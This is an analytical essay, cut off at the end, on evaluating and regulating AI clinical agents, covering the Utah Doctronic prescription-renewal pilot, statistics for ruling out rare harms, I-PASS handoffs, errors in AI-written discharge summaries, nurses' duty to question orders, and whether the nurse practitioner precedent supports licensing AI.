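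An AI's rate of agreement with physicians can understate its performance, because the AI is sometimes right when they disagree. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied 461 virtual urgent care visits in which an AI system from the company K Health interviewed the patient before the physician did. The AI's and physician's recommendations matched in 57 percent of visits, but expert reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77 percent of visits and the physicians' in 67 percent. K Health funded the study, and the system made recommendations only when it was sufficiently confident.

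Doctronic's proposal to Utah relied on a similar comparison. In 500 urgent care visits, its AI and the clinician agreed on the leading diagnosis in 81 percent and on the treatment plan in 99.2 percent. So in at least 91 visits they disagreed about the diagnosis but had matching plans. Treatment for different minor illnesses is often much the same, but the criteria for matching plans must also have been fairly loose. Doctronic's chief executive co-wrote the study. More importantly, urgent care visits concern new complaints, while the pilot concerns whether patients should stay on a drug they already take.

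### How many cases rule out a rare harm

Counting harms is better than counting agreements, but by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, rare harms require a great many cases. To see where the rule comes from, let *p* be the chance that a renewal causes a particular serious harm. If cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

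(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Cases with no harm | Highest plausible rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 100 (the AMIE conversations) | 1 in 33 |
| 250 (Phase One, counted by patient) | 1 in 83 |
| 600 (slightly more than the AI completed by September) | 1 in 200 |
| 1,250 (Phases One and Two together) | 1 in 417 |
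| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A harm that affects 1 in 1,000 renewals would hurt 100 people in every 100,000 renewals, which would be serious for a service meant to handle a large share of a state's routine prescriptions. Utah could complete Phases One and Two without seeing this harm and still be unable to rule it out. At the pilot's pace through September, completing 30,000 renewals would take more than 37 years. If one harm occurred in *n* renewals, the upper bound on the harm rate would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and Utah would need over 50% more renewals to reach the same assurance.

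Even these figures are too optimistic for Doctronic. In Phase One, a doctor can stop a dangerous renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, so a clean record would reflect the doctor's review as well as the AI's decisions. Some harms would also go unnoticed. Doctronic must report adverse outcomes when it "becomes aware" of them, but a patient who bleeds six weeks after renewing a blood thinner may go to a hospital whose staff have never heard of Doctronic.

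Pooling the drugs is also a problem because ten thousand uneventful renewals of allergy pills would provide almost no evidence about the safety of renewing flecainide. The bound has to apply separately to each group of drugs with similar risks, and the riskiest groups may have the fewest patients.

The sampling in Phase Three could also miss a rare error. Suppose the AI makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of every 1,000 renewals and handles 10,000 of them. Physicians who reviewed 10 percent would see one such mistake on average, but they would have about a 37 percent chance of seeing none. With a 5 percent sample, that chance would be about 61 percent. Reviewing a larger share of renewals for high-risk drugs and a smaller share for allergy pills would make more sense.

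An AI that causes a few injuries could still be worthwhile if it prevents more. Running out of medicine also harms patients, and the state's memo cites an estimate that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had no robust evidence of benefit in the spring, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

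### What Utah would need to publish

The state has said that it will publish the pilot's findings. To show whether the AI is safe enough to work with less review, it would need to release at least the following:

- The current phase, the date it began, the version of the software, and the number of patients and renewals in each group of drugs.
- What happened to every request. Of the 2,317 requests through September, the AI didn't complete more than 1,700. It matters a good deal whether those patients gave up, asked for a drug that wasn't on the list, or had a problem that the AI correctly escalated.
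- A table of the AI's decisions against the physicians' decisions, with approvals and refusals separate. At least some of the physicians should decide before they see the AI's answer, and have the patient's full medical record.
- Hospital visits, deaths and drug changes in the 90 days after each renewal, taken from insurance claims or hospital records instead of complaints to the company.
- The same outcomes for similar patients who renewed through a doctor, ideally with chance determining who used which service. The office itself warns that the patients who choose Doctronic may differ from other patients in unknown ways.
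- Near misses, including every renewal that a physician or pharmacist stopped, with an independent rating of how much harm it could have done.
- The pass mark for leaving each phase, set before the results come in. If Utah wanted to rule out serious harm in more than 1 in 1,000 renewals of blood thinners, it would need to follow about 3,000 of those renewals and find none, which is twelve times the 250 cases in Phase One.

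## Handoffs between AI agents, nurses and doctors

Doctronic's AI must escalate complicated renewals to a doctor, and an agent that replaces potassium should stop when the patient's kidneys are failing. Every limit on what an agent may do creates a point where a human has to take over. Information can get lost in the handoff, and the person taking over, who usually knows less about the case, may not realize that they are now responsible for the patient. A narrower scope reduces the harm an agent can do alone but creates more handoffs, so patients benefit only if the handoffs work.

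### How often human teams fail to communicate

The largest body of evidence comes from lawsuits. CRICO Strategies, an offshoot of the company that insures Harvard-affiliated hospitals, analyzed 23,658 American malpractice cases from 2009 to 2013. Poor communication contributed to 30 percent of them, according to CRICO's *Communication Failures Linked to 1,744 Deaths in Five Years* (2016). The share was 26 percent for surgery and 38 percent for general medicine (CRICO Strategies, 2015). In one case, described in Becker's ASC Review's *Communication errors result in deaths, costly malpractice suits*, a nurse didn't tell a surgeon that a patient had abdominal pain and a falling red blood cell level, and the patient died of a hemorrhage.

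These figures cover all communication, including conversations with patients. A later study of 498 claims looked at handoffs separately. Business Wire's *Journal of Patient Safety Study Shows I-PASS Can Significantly Decrease Likelihood* reports that almost half of the claims involved a communication failure and 40 percent of those failures involved a handoff, which is roughly one claim in five. The researchers thought a standard handoff tool would probably have prevented 77 percent of the handoff cases, according to CRICO's *Improving Patient Handoffs Helps Reduce Malpractice Claims* (2022). That estimate may be too high, because one of the researchers co-founded the institute behind the tool, and it is easy to see in hindsight what would have helped. Claims also don't measure how often handoffs fail, since most injured patients never sue and nobody counts the handoffs that go well.

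### What I-PASS transfers

The tool in question is I-PASS, a structure for handoffs that many American hospitals use when doctors change shifts. Its name stands for five parts. For the patient with a potassium of 3.1 and a creatinine that has doubled since yesterday, a resident going home might cover them like this:

- Illness severity. The resident calls the patient a "watcher", meaning someone who could get worse, so the incoming doctor knows whom to see first.
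- Patient summary. The resident explains why the patient is in the hospital, what has happened since, and how both blood results have changed.
- Action list. Someone must repeat the potassium at six and find out why the kidneys are failing. Each task has an owner and a time.
- Situation awareness and contingency plans. The resident says what might go wrong and what to do about it, such as calling the attending if the heart rhythm changes.
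- Synthesis by receiver. The incoming doctor summarizes the case aloud, asks questions and repeats the main tasks.

Unlike a read receipt on an electronic message, the repeat-back exposes a misunderstanding while the person who can correct it is still in the room, and it makes the transfer of responsibility explicit because the incoming doctor has said what they will do.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested the I-PASS handoff program across 10,740 admissions in nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, trained the residents over the next six, and counted errors again in the same months a year after the first count. Research nurses searched patients' records and incident reports for possible errors. Two physicians classified each incident without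 knowing whether it came from before or after the training.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Injuries from care that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23 percent and preventable injuries by 30 percent, while handoffs took about as long as before, at two and a half minutes per patient. The rate of unpreventable injuries, in the last row of the table, barely changed. Better handoffs shouldn't affect that rate, so its stability makes it less likely that the patients were healthier in the second period. Still, the study had no control group, and The Hospitalist (2015) pointed out that a before-and-after comparison can't establish cause.

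Medication errors didn't fall, even though errors in diagnosis did, so a good handoff may do little to stop a wrong potassium dose. The residents also attended a two-hour workshop, practiced in role-plays, and had senior doctors observe their handoffs and give feedback. A vendor that has its AI agent write notes under the five I-PASS headings has copied the easiest part of the program but not the training or feedback.

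Later studies show clearer improvement in handoffs than in patients' health. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better after 18 months. It found no significant change in readmissions or complications such as urinary infections, although some of these are rare enough that the study could have missed a real improvement. An audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, also found more complete handoffs. The evidence is strongest for residents, and *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* treats it as an open question whether experienced physicians would keep using I-PASS.

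### Handoff notes and discharge summaries written by AI

Researchers have tested AI on writing two handoff documents, the note from the emergency department to the ward and the discharge summary for the patient's next doctor. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported an early test in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*. They trained Llama 2, a small open model, on records from a New York hospital. Three emergency physicians, who had also helped build the system, then compared its notes for 50 patients with doctors' notes.

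Reviewers rated the AI notes 4.06 out of 5 for safety and the doctors' notes 4.50. In 13 of 150 ratings, the AI note received the second most serious safety score for missing information, and in 11 it did for faulty logic. The doctors' notes never scored that badly on either. Made-up facts were rare and mostly harmless. Automatic measures, which compare a text's wording with a reference, put the AI notes well ahead, so a hospital that relied on those measures would have chosen the less safe notes.

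Stronger models also left things out. Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, had 22 physicians review summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them. The AI summaries contained an average of 2.91 errors, compared with 1.82 in the doctors' summaries. The typical AI error was no more dangerous than the typical human one, but the greater number of errors made the potential for harm per summary higher (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7). The AI summaries were also shorter and easier to follow, which may make their omissions harder to notice.

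*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested unedited summaries from Epic's AI tool at a Dutch hospital. Both reviewers trusted the AI summary in 85 percent of 292 cases and the doctor's summary in 96 percent. Of the 20 least complete AI summaries, ten left out part of what happened in the hospital and nine left out the plan. The reviewers noticed no hallucinations, but they couldn't see the patients' full records, so they had little chance of spotting a plausible invention or a missing important fact.

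At Stanford, eleven physicians received AI drafts every morning for ten weeks in 2025. They reported omissions in 25 of 100 drafts, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two, according to the university's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). One doctor thought a draft could cause moderate harm. It correctly said that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but didn't mention that the nine-day treatment was over and that the pills were meant to prevent a different problem. The next doctor might have thought the infection still needed treatment, although independent reviewers later decided that the draft posed no risk. Most of the feedback concerned drafts that doctors had chosen to use, so the full set may have been worse.

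Editing doesn't reliably remove false statements from AI-written summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), residents had ten minutes with a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Senior physicians found the edited AI versions more complete than the edited human ones, but they judged the human version freer of false statements in 52 of 200 comparisons and the AI version in 19. The differences were mostly slight, and the tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which lost the order of events because they were summarizing summaries.

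Nurses have begun using similar tools at shift changes. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool* reports on a pilot in five American hospitals, where nurses at one site rated the tool 86 percent accurate. Three Taiwanese hospitals save time by using AI for routine nursing handovers, but *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* leaves comparing the drafts with nurses' final versions to future work. Today's models are much better than most of those in these studies, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the tendency to omit information seems to have persisted.

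### Facts that go missing

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the notes. Of 565 notes, 31 percent had at least one confirmed failure. The largest group of failures involved allergies and drugs that the notes left out or got wrong.

Vendors often use a second model to check the first one's notes. Fox and colleagues removed, added or altered a fact in accurate notes, then tested whether various AI checkers scored the damaged note below the original. Guessing would succeed half the time. The checkers succeeded in 79 to 94 percent of cases with an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent of cases with a missing fact, where the note contained no false statement to examine.

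Checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the two best methods still caught only 25 and 37 percent of the notes with omissions. Fox works for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, and so has an interest in showing that ordinary checks fail. But Fox and colleagues released the test notes, so others can repeat the work. Each type of agent handoff should have a list of required facts, written in advance, so that a potassium handoff without a creatinine value, for example, fails automatically.

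A doctor may need facts that were never in the record. The record has the creatinine, but perhaps only the nurse knows that the patient has drunk nothing all day. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines computer logs with a worker's own account, labels the source of each fact and marks conflicts. In 13 test cases from a nonmedical task, the combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone. They also contained far fewer false statements than summaries by a model that was simply given both sources. Nobody tried to continue the task from these reports, so we don't know whether they would help a real recipient.

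Designs that split a job among several agents add handoffs that no clinician sees. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which medical agents that worked well separately did poorly as a team. Agents that rarely hallucinated alone did so at rates approaching 14 percent when connected, because errors by earlier agents led later ones to make things up. If one agent leaves out a fact, the next can end up stating something false. Fan and colleagues found that studies of medical agents assess error recovery less consistently than accuracy, so it is hard to know how common this problem is.

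### Alerts that nobody owns

Even a complete alert can fail if each recipient assumes that someone else will act. Singh and colleagues (2009) followed 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans in the US veterans' health system. Clinicians hadn't acknowledged 18 percent of them after two weeks, and nearly 8 percent of the patients had no timely follow-up. Sending the alert to two clinicians instead of one roughly doubled the odds that nobody followed up. Follow-up was about as likely to fail whether or not a clinician had acknowledged the alert.

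Those alerts came from ordinary software, but an agent could easily repeat the mistake. If it messages "the ward team" about the potassium, the nurse may expect the resident to respond while the resident expects the nurse to call. Worse, the agent may write "physician notified" in the record when the physician is in surgery and hasn't seen the message. The next person to read the record will think someone is dealing with the problem.

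*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sketches rules for an agent that coordinates hospital discharges. The agent must stop if chart data is still missing after two hours, and it passes the case to the on-call clinician when it runs out of time. These rules are sensible but untested. They don't cover what happens if the on-call clinician doesn't answer, which is where the alerts in the veterans' system failed.

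### Escalating too late or too often

An agent can escalate too late because it never asked the right question. In a small simulation reported in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), a patient with diabetes was vomiting and had skipped insulin, which can be fatal. The patient disclosed medical facts only when asked. Diabetes came up in one of six conversations before the patient mentioned the skipped insulin. Once the patient did, every model recognized the danger and escalated its advice. In another case, about calf pain, all six conversations revealed a long car ride, which suggested a blood clot.

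Six conversations per case are too few to estimate a failure rate. But if the pattern holds, telling an agent to escalate dangerous cases won't be enough, because it may not learn that a case is dangerous. The agent would also need a list of questions to ask before it decides that a case is routine.

An agent that escalates too often wears out the people it calls, much as irrelevant drug warnings do. Suppose an agent watches 200 patients overnight and two of them need a doctor. If it flags both but also flags 10 percent of the others, the doctor gets about 22 calls, and one in eleven matters. At 2 percent, the doctor gets about six calls, and one in three matters. A stricter threshold can cut the false alarms but may miss one of the two sick patients. It may be safer to keep the threshold low and sort the calls by urgency, so that the agent phones about a dangerous potassium level at once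 and saves a slightly abnormal one for the morning round.

### When the nurse disagrees

In March 2025 the Associated Press described a case in an emergency room in Henderson, Nevada. Hospital software flagged a new patient for possible sepsis, and the hospital's protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Adam Hart, a nurse, found that the patient was on dialysis and could be harmed by that much fluid. A supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway. The patient got a slower infusion only after a nearby doctor stepped in.

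The software was an alert system, not an agent, and most of the pressure came from the protocol and the supervisor. An agent that wrote an instruction with a dose and a deadline would probably add to that pressure. Hart's patient was also lucky that a doctor was nearby.

An agent's message generally doesn't legally authorize a nurse to give a prescription drug. The message may pass on a doctor's signed order or point out that a patient fits a standing order, in which case the nurse acts on the clinicians' authority. A nurse can also follow an agent's suggestion to do something that needs no order, such as rechecking a blood pressure. These messages may look identical on a phone, so each one should name the clinician whose order it carries or be labeled a suggestion. If a state passed the Cicero act, a licensed AI company could order many drugs itself, and nurses would have to know which companies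 had that power.

Nurses don't have to carry out an order just because it is lawful. Under the Texas Board of Nursing's standards of practice, nurses must question any order they have reason to believe is inaccurate, ineffective or harmful for the patient by consulting the appropriate licensed practitioner. If they decide not to follow the order, they must tell the practitioner who gave it. The board wrote this rule for orders from people, so it works with an AI agent only if a particular clinician is responsible for each instruction and the nurse can reach that clinician quickly.

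A nurse who obeys a bad instruction can lose their license. In *Lunsford v. Board of Nurse Examiners* (1983), a man came to a small Texas hospital with chest pain, and a doctor told the nurse to send him to another hospital. The nurse did so without properly assessing him, and he died on the way. The board suspended the nurse's license for a year. The court upheld the suspension, reasoning that a nurse's duty to the patient comes from the license and that a doctor's instruction doesn't remove it. An AI agent's instruction is unlikely to remove that duty either. Texas law also protects nurses from punishment for refusing in good faith to do something that would break the board's rules. That protection matters if a hospital tracks how often its nurses depart from the agent's recommendations.

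### A handoff rule for agents, and a trial of it

When one doctor hands a patient to another, the first stays responsible until the second accepts. An AI agent can't hold that responsibility, so when an agent hands off a patient, the rule has to name a person who is responsible until someone accepts. On a ward, this is normally the doctor on call. For an online service, the company would have to designate a physician.

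The table applies such a rule to the patient whose creatinine has doubled. The times are examples, and a hospital would set its own based on urgency.

| The rule should specify | In this case |
|---|---|
| When the agent must hand off | Potassium is low and creatinine is outside the standing order's limits |
| Who receives the case | The doctor on call, by name. The nurse gets a copy marked "for information" |
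| What the message contains | The five I-PASS parts, both creatinine values with their times, what the agent has already done, and what it couldn't find out |
| What counts as acceptance | The doctor restates the problem and the next step. Opening the message isn't enough |
| What happens without acceptance | The agent phones the doctor after 10 minutes and the attending after 20, and tells the nurse |
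| How the nurse can object | The nurse holds any potassium, records the reason and calls the doctor, with no penalty |

Software could check the doctor's restatement against the record and flag omissions, such as the kidneys. Handoffs to an AI agent need more caution. A language model can repeat a nurse's instructions perfectly and then not follow them, so its repeat-back is weaker evidence than a person's.

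The I-PASS study couldn't show which part of the program helped, and a trial of agents should avoid that problem. Researchers could randomly assign each ward one of three ways for an agent to hand off a case: an ordinary text message, a structured note, or a structured note with the rules on acceptance and escalation. They would measure the time until a clinician with the authority to act did so, how many cases nobody had accepted after 20 minutes, and how many calls were unnecessary. Detecting a fall in preventable injuries as large as the one in the I-PASS study would take well over 3,100 admissions in each group.

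Nurses' refusals are better studied in simulation, because no ethics committee would let an agent send nurses dangerous instructions about real patients. Nurses on a mock ward would receive correct and wrong instructions, with and without a doctor they could reach by phone. The researchers would count the wrong instructions nurses carried out and the correct ones they refused. If nurses refused far more of the wrong instructions when they could reach a doctor, hospitals would need to keep a doctor available at night, which would use up some of the time the agent was meant to save.

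## Does the record of nurse practitioners support licensing AI?

Advocates of licensing AI treat the independence of nurse practitioners, who have taken over work from doctors, as a precedent. The Cicero Institute writes that nurse practitioners "followed this path" of supervised practice and steady improvement, and that its proposed act would put AI on the same path. Bressman and colleagues also draw on the profession. A table in Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* pairs the supervision agreements of nurse practitioners with guidance on how closely a clinician should oversee each AI function.

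Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nurse practitioners took on doctors' tasks under doctors' supervision.
2. Studies showed that their patients did about as well as doctors' patients.
3. States then removed the supervision, and more people got care.
4. AI agents resemble nurse practitioners in the ways that made this work.

Therefore, states should let AI agents earn independence by the same steps.

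Much depends on whether agents really do resemble nurse practitioners, but the history is also less tidy than the argument suggests.

### From Colorado to the Missouri Supreme Court

In 1965 the nurse Loretta Ford and the physician Henry Silver created the first program to train nurses in primary care for underserved people, according to *Barriers to Practice and the Impact on Health Care* (Peterson, 2017). Some state medical societies and some nursing organizations resisted the new role in the 1970s, according to *Nurse Practitioner*, an article on whether Saudi Arabia should adopt the role.

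*Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983) concerned two Missouri nurses with postgraduate training in obstetrics and gynecology. They worked for a nonprofit agency that served about 3,500 people a year, many of them poor. They did breast and pelvic examinations and provided contraceptive pills and intrauterine devices under standing orders signed by the agency's physicians. If they found a possible reason not to use a contraceptive, they referred the patient to a physician. The state medical board threatened to charge the nurses with practicing medicine without a license and the physicians with helping them. The nurses and physicians sued and lost at trial, but won in the Supreme Court of Missouri.

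The court relied on a 1975 state law that dropped the requirement for physicians to supervise nurses directly and defined nursing by an open-ended list of activities. It held that nurses are making a nursing diagnosis, not practicing medicine, when they check for symptoms described in a standing order so that they can give the treatment physicians prescribed in it. It declined to draw a general line between the two professions. It called knowing the limits of one's knowledge "the hallmark of the professional" and expected nurses to refer patients to a physician when they reached those limits or the limits of the orders.

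The ruling made protocol-based care lawful nursing, but it didn't make nurses independent. The physicians had written the orders for named nurses, and the board had not challenged the nurses' training or skill. Missouri still requires advanced practice nurses to have a written arrangement with a physician before they perform delegated medical acts, according to the Missouri Division of Professional Registration's *Nursing & Collaborative Practice*. Other states granted independence through legislation, and Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) lists 27 states and the District of Columbia as allowing full practice.

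### How patients fared

In 2000, Mundinger and colleagues published the first large randomized trial, which assigned 1,316 patients in New York to nurse practitioners or physicians for six months. Asthma, diabetes and high blood pressure improved similarly in both groups, according to California Healthline's *JAMA*. Medical Economics reports that the nurse practitioners ran an independent practice, with authority to prescribe and admit patients to the hospital. Their patients with high blood pressure had slightly lower diastolic readings than the physicians' patients (82 against 85 millimeters of mercury).

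According to FPM's *NPs rival MDs in primary care, says study* (2000), the physician Harold Sox called the evidence that the two professions are interchangeable "far from convincing". The trial lasted only six months, a short time in chronic disease, and hardly tested the diagnosis of new or complicated illness. *Primary care outcomes in patients treated by nurse practitioners or physicians* (Lenz, Mundinger and colleagues, 2004) followed 406 adults for two years and still found no difference in health. That answers the objection about time but not the one about difficult cases.

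*Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review, combined 18 randomized trials. In the eight trials that reported deaths, covering 36,529 patients, about 4.8 per 1,000 died under nurses' care and 6.3 per 1,000 under doctors' care. The risk ratio was 0.77 (95 percent confidence interval 0.57 to 1.03), so the difference could be due to chance. Blood pressure and patient satisfaction were probably slightly better with nurses, whose consultations were probably longer. In many of the trials, however, the nurses could ask a doctor for advice, so the results support nurse-led care more strongly than they support nurses working alone.

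Cochrane's *Nurses match doctors in delivering hospital care* reports that a newer review similarly found little or no difference in deaths or safety events across 82 randomized studies with over 28,000 patients. Some of the nurses worked autonomously, while others worked under supervision or followed protocols.

The least favorable evidence comes from emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which began letting nurse practitioners work without physician supervision in December 2016. In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million visits to 44 of these departments over the next three years. The departments gave nurse practitioners the healthier patients, so a simple comparison with physicians would have been misleading. Chan and Chen instead estimated the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner by comparing similar days with different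 staffing. Patients were more likely to see a nurse practitioner when more were on duty, and because departments set schedules months ahead, it was largely a matter of chance which patients arrived at those times.

| | Nurse practitioners' patients | Physicians' patients | Estimated effect of seeing a nurse practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the department | 120 minutes | 175 minutes | 11% longer |
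| Cost of the visit | $813 | $978 | 7% higher |
| Preventable hospitalization within 30 days | 0.8% | 1.4% | 20% higher |

Nurse practitioners do better than physicians on all three measures in the raw figures, but worse in the estimated effects. The estimated effect on the last measure is roughly one extra hospitalization per 400 visits. Chan and Chen found no significant effect on deaths.

The gaps in time and cost were smaller for patients with simpler or less severe conditions, which fits the better results from primary care. Performance also varied more within each profession than between the two. In randomly chosen pairs, the nurse practitioner outperformed the physician up to 38 percent of the time. Chan, interviewed in Smith's *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, called professional title a "coarse signal" and warned that the findings might not apply to primary care.

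The research supports a limited version of the claim about outcomes. Nurses, often with a doctor available, do about as well as doctors in routine and follow-up care, but nurse practitioners do somewhat worse on average with emergency patients.

The evidence also didn't always come before the law. Only two of the 18 trials that Laurant and colleagues reviewed are older than Missouri's 1975 act, and Chan and Chen could study unsupervised practice only because the VA had already allowed it. Advocates of AI licensing can reasonably answer that nobody can collect evidence about unsupervised work while the law forbids it, which is why they want a regulatory sandbox. But in that case, the history of nurse practitioners is a precedent for taking a risk before the evidence is complete, and the risk may be different with software.

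### Whether more people got care

Wider scope seems to have improved access somewhat, though not everywhere. Xue, Kannan and colleagues, in *Full Scope-of-Practice Regulation is Associated With Higher Supply of Nurse Practitioners*, found more nurse practitioners in rural and shortage counties in states that allowed full practice. But those states may differ in other ways, and a dissertation that used the timing of law changes, *Effects of State Scope of Practice Laws on Supply of Nurse Practitioners*, found that the supply in rural counties fell 12.5 percent after nurse practitioners gained independence. The AMA argues on its *Scope of Practice* page that nurse practitioners tend to work in the same areas as physicians whatever the law.

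Dillender, Lo Sasso and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for the modest gains. When states widened nurse practitioners' scope of practice, employers advertised more jobs for them and raised their pay, but employment grew only mildly because the supply of nurse practitioners responded little.

The effects on patients are more encouraging. *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare* (McMichael, 2026) used data from more than 20 states between 2010 and 2019 to examine hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented. Full practice authority reduced admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure, most of all among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Patients who were still admitted stayed longer, as one would expect if milder cases were now treated elsewhere.

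In *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, Ahn (2025) found a less favorable pattern in national survey data. After states granted nurse practitioners independence, people with three or more chronic conditions saw them more often and doctors less often. Diagnoses of common chronic diseases increased, but people rated their own health slightly lower, and the sickest patients used emergency departments more. Nurse practitioners may have been finding previously unnoticed illness or treating some of it poorly, and the study can't fully separate these explanations.

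The modest gains in access may help the case for AI. A nurse practitioner needs at least five years of university, while a company can start another copy of an agent in minutes. If a shortage of people limited the earlier reforms, AI agents could improve access more. They would still need local staff to draw blood, give injections and see the patients they escalate.

### What agents have in common with nurse practitioners

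The strongest similarity between nurse practitioners and AI is that independence can come in stages. According to Ahn, Colorado required 3,600 hours of mentorship, and Virginia let nurse practitioners with five years of full-time experience work without a written agreement. Bressman and Bergman both propose a similar approach for AI, counting supervised cases instead of hours.

The Cicero act follows the precedent less closely, because the state may require physician review in the act's sandbox but doesn't have to. A company could therefore start with far less clinical supervision than the Missouri nurses had.

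AI agents can also follow protocols, as nurse practitioners do. An agent that checks a patient's creatinine against the cutoff in a potassium standing order does much the same thing as the Missouri nurses who checked for listed reasons to withhold a contraceptive. But the court in *Sermchief* could approve the nurses' work only because state law exempted licensed nurses from the ban on practicing medicine. Software has no such exemption, so the case is more useful for persuading a legislature than a judge.

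The turf disputes also resemble earlier ones. When South Dakota widened physician assistants' scope of practice in 2025, legislators raised the required collaboration from 2,080 hours to 6,000 and specified that it had to be with a physician, according to the AMA (2025). Thresholds like these can come from bargaining as much as from evidence. Joanne Spetz, a health economist, argues in Healthforce Center at UCSF's *A Policy Perspective* that no evidence shows better outcomes in states that require supervision for a nurse practitioner's whole career. Doctors' organizations may be wrong about AI for similar reasons, but their mistakes about nurses don't show that an agent is safe.

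### Where the comparison breaks down

Nurse practitioners make different mistakes, whereas copies of an AI agent share theirs. Suppose each of 100 clinics has a nurse practitioner with a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding a particular dangerous drug interaction. On average one clinic is affected, and the chance that more than five are is below 1 in 1,000. If all 100 clinics use one agent with the same 1 percent chance, the average is unchanged, but there is a 1 percent chance that every clinic is affected. Advocates reply that a repeated fault is easier to find and that one correction fixes every copy. This is a good reply if someone collects reports from all the clinics, because each clinic on its own might see only one odd case.

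The threat of losing a license may also have contributed to nurse practitioners' good results. They worked under that threat throughout these studies, so the research can't show how well they would have done without it. An AI agent has no career to protect, so advocates of licensing would penalize the company instead. They can also point out that software doesn't get careless when nobody is watching. Fines and suspensions could work well against a company that tests its agents inadequately, but they don't make an agent more cautious with the patient it is treating now.

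An AI agent's competence is harder to predict than a nurse practitioner's. Chan and Chen found that nurse practitioners' disadvantage in time and cost grew with the complexity of the case, so a department can manage the risk by giving them simpler patients. A language model may handle a rare disease well and then get a routine dose wrong, so giving it patients who seem simple to a doctor offers less protection. Advocates of task authorization can answer that they would restrict the agent to tasks it does well, but that doesn't justify a broad license.

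Nurse practitioners can also physically examine patients. Pelvic examinations were central to the work in *Sermchief*, and a nurse practitioner in a clinic can feel an abdomen or notice that a patient is short of breath. Advocates answer that clinicians already treat patients by telemedicine without touching them, and that assistants can take measurements for the agent. This argument is persuasive for adjusting a blood pressure drug from home readings. For new abdominal pain, the agent needs someone who can examine the patient and knows what to look for, and a clinic with such a person may not need the agent to work alone.

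The last difference is that AI agents change faster than nursing education. The first large trial appeared 35 years after Ford and Silver's program, and it is still informative because nursing education changes slowly. A two-year study like Lenz and colleagues' might outlast several versions of an agent. Overnight retesting, which advocates can point to, can't shorten the time it takes for a patient to recover or for a drug's slow harm to appear. Advocates might better reply that states don't test every nurse practitioner in a trial either, but rely on schools and examinations that have turned out competent people for decades. A regulator could similarly come to trust a developer's process if several successive versions had each done well with patients.

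### Findings that would strengthen the analogy

The most useful finding would be that patients randomly assigned to an agent working alone do as well as those assigned to a clinician. Agents escalate difficult cases, so the patients they keep will tend to be healthier, as nurse practitioners' patients were in the VA. Any comparison therefore has to count escalated patients in the agent's group. Where randomizing individuals is impractical, a health system could switch the agent on and off on a preset schedule and compare all patients who arrived on days with the agent to all who arrived on days without it. The study would have to be large enough to detect a difference as small as one hospitalization per 400 visits.

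Researchers would also need to show that an agent recognizes its limits, as the Missouri court expected of nurses. This depends partly on calibration, which is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent reports 95 percent confidence in each of 1,000 decisions, about 950 should be correct. Calibration has to hold for unusual patients as well as on average, and the agent has to escalate when its confidence is low.

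The argument about access needs its own evidence, and McMichael's measure, avoidable admissions for diabetes, would suit it well. If these admissions fell more in shortage counties after an agent arrived than in similar counties without one, advocates could claim the benefit that wider scope for nurse practitioners brought some patients. But an agent whose users mostly had a doctor already would mainly be saving them a visit.

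## How software can hold an agent to its permitted tasks

An AI agent has no license to lose, so a hospital has to build limits on the agent's tasks into the software. Engineers have published several designs that suit clear limits, such as a ban on signing orders. It is harder to decide when an agent should stop and call a clinician about a case that its permissions cover.

### From a rule to a permission

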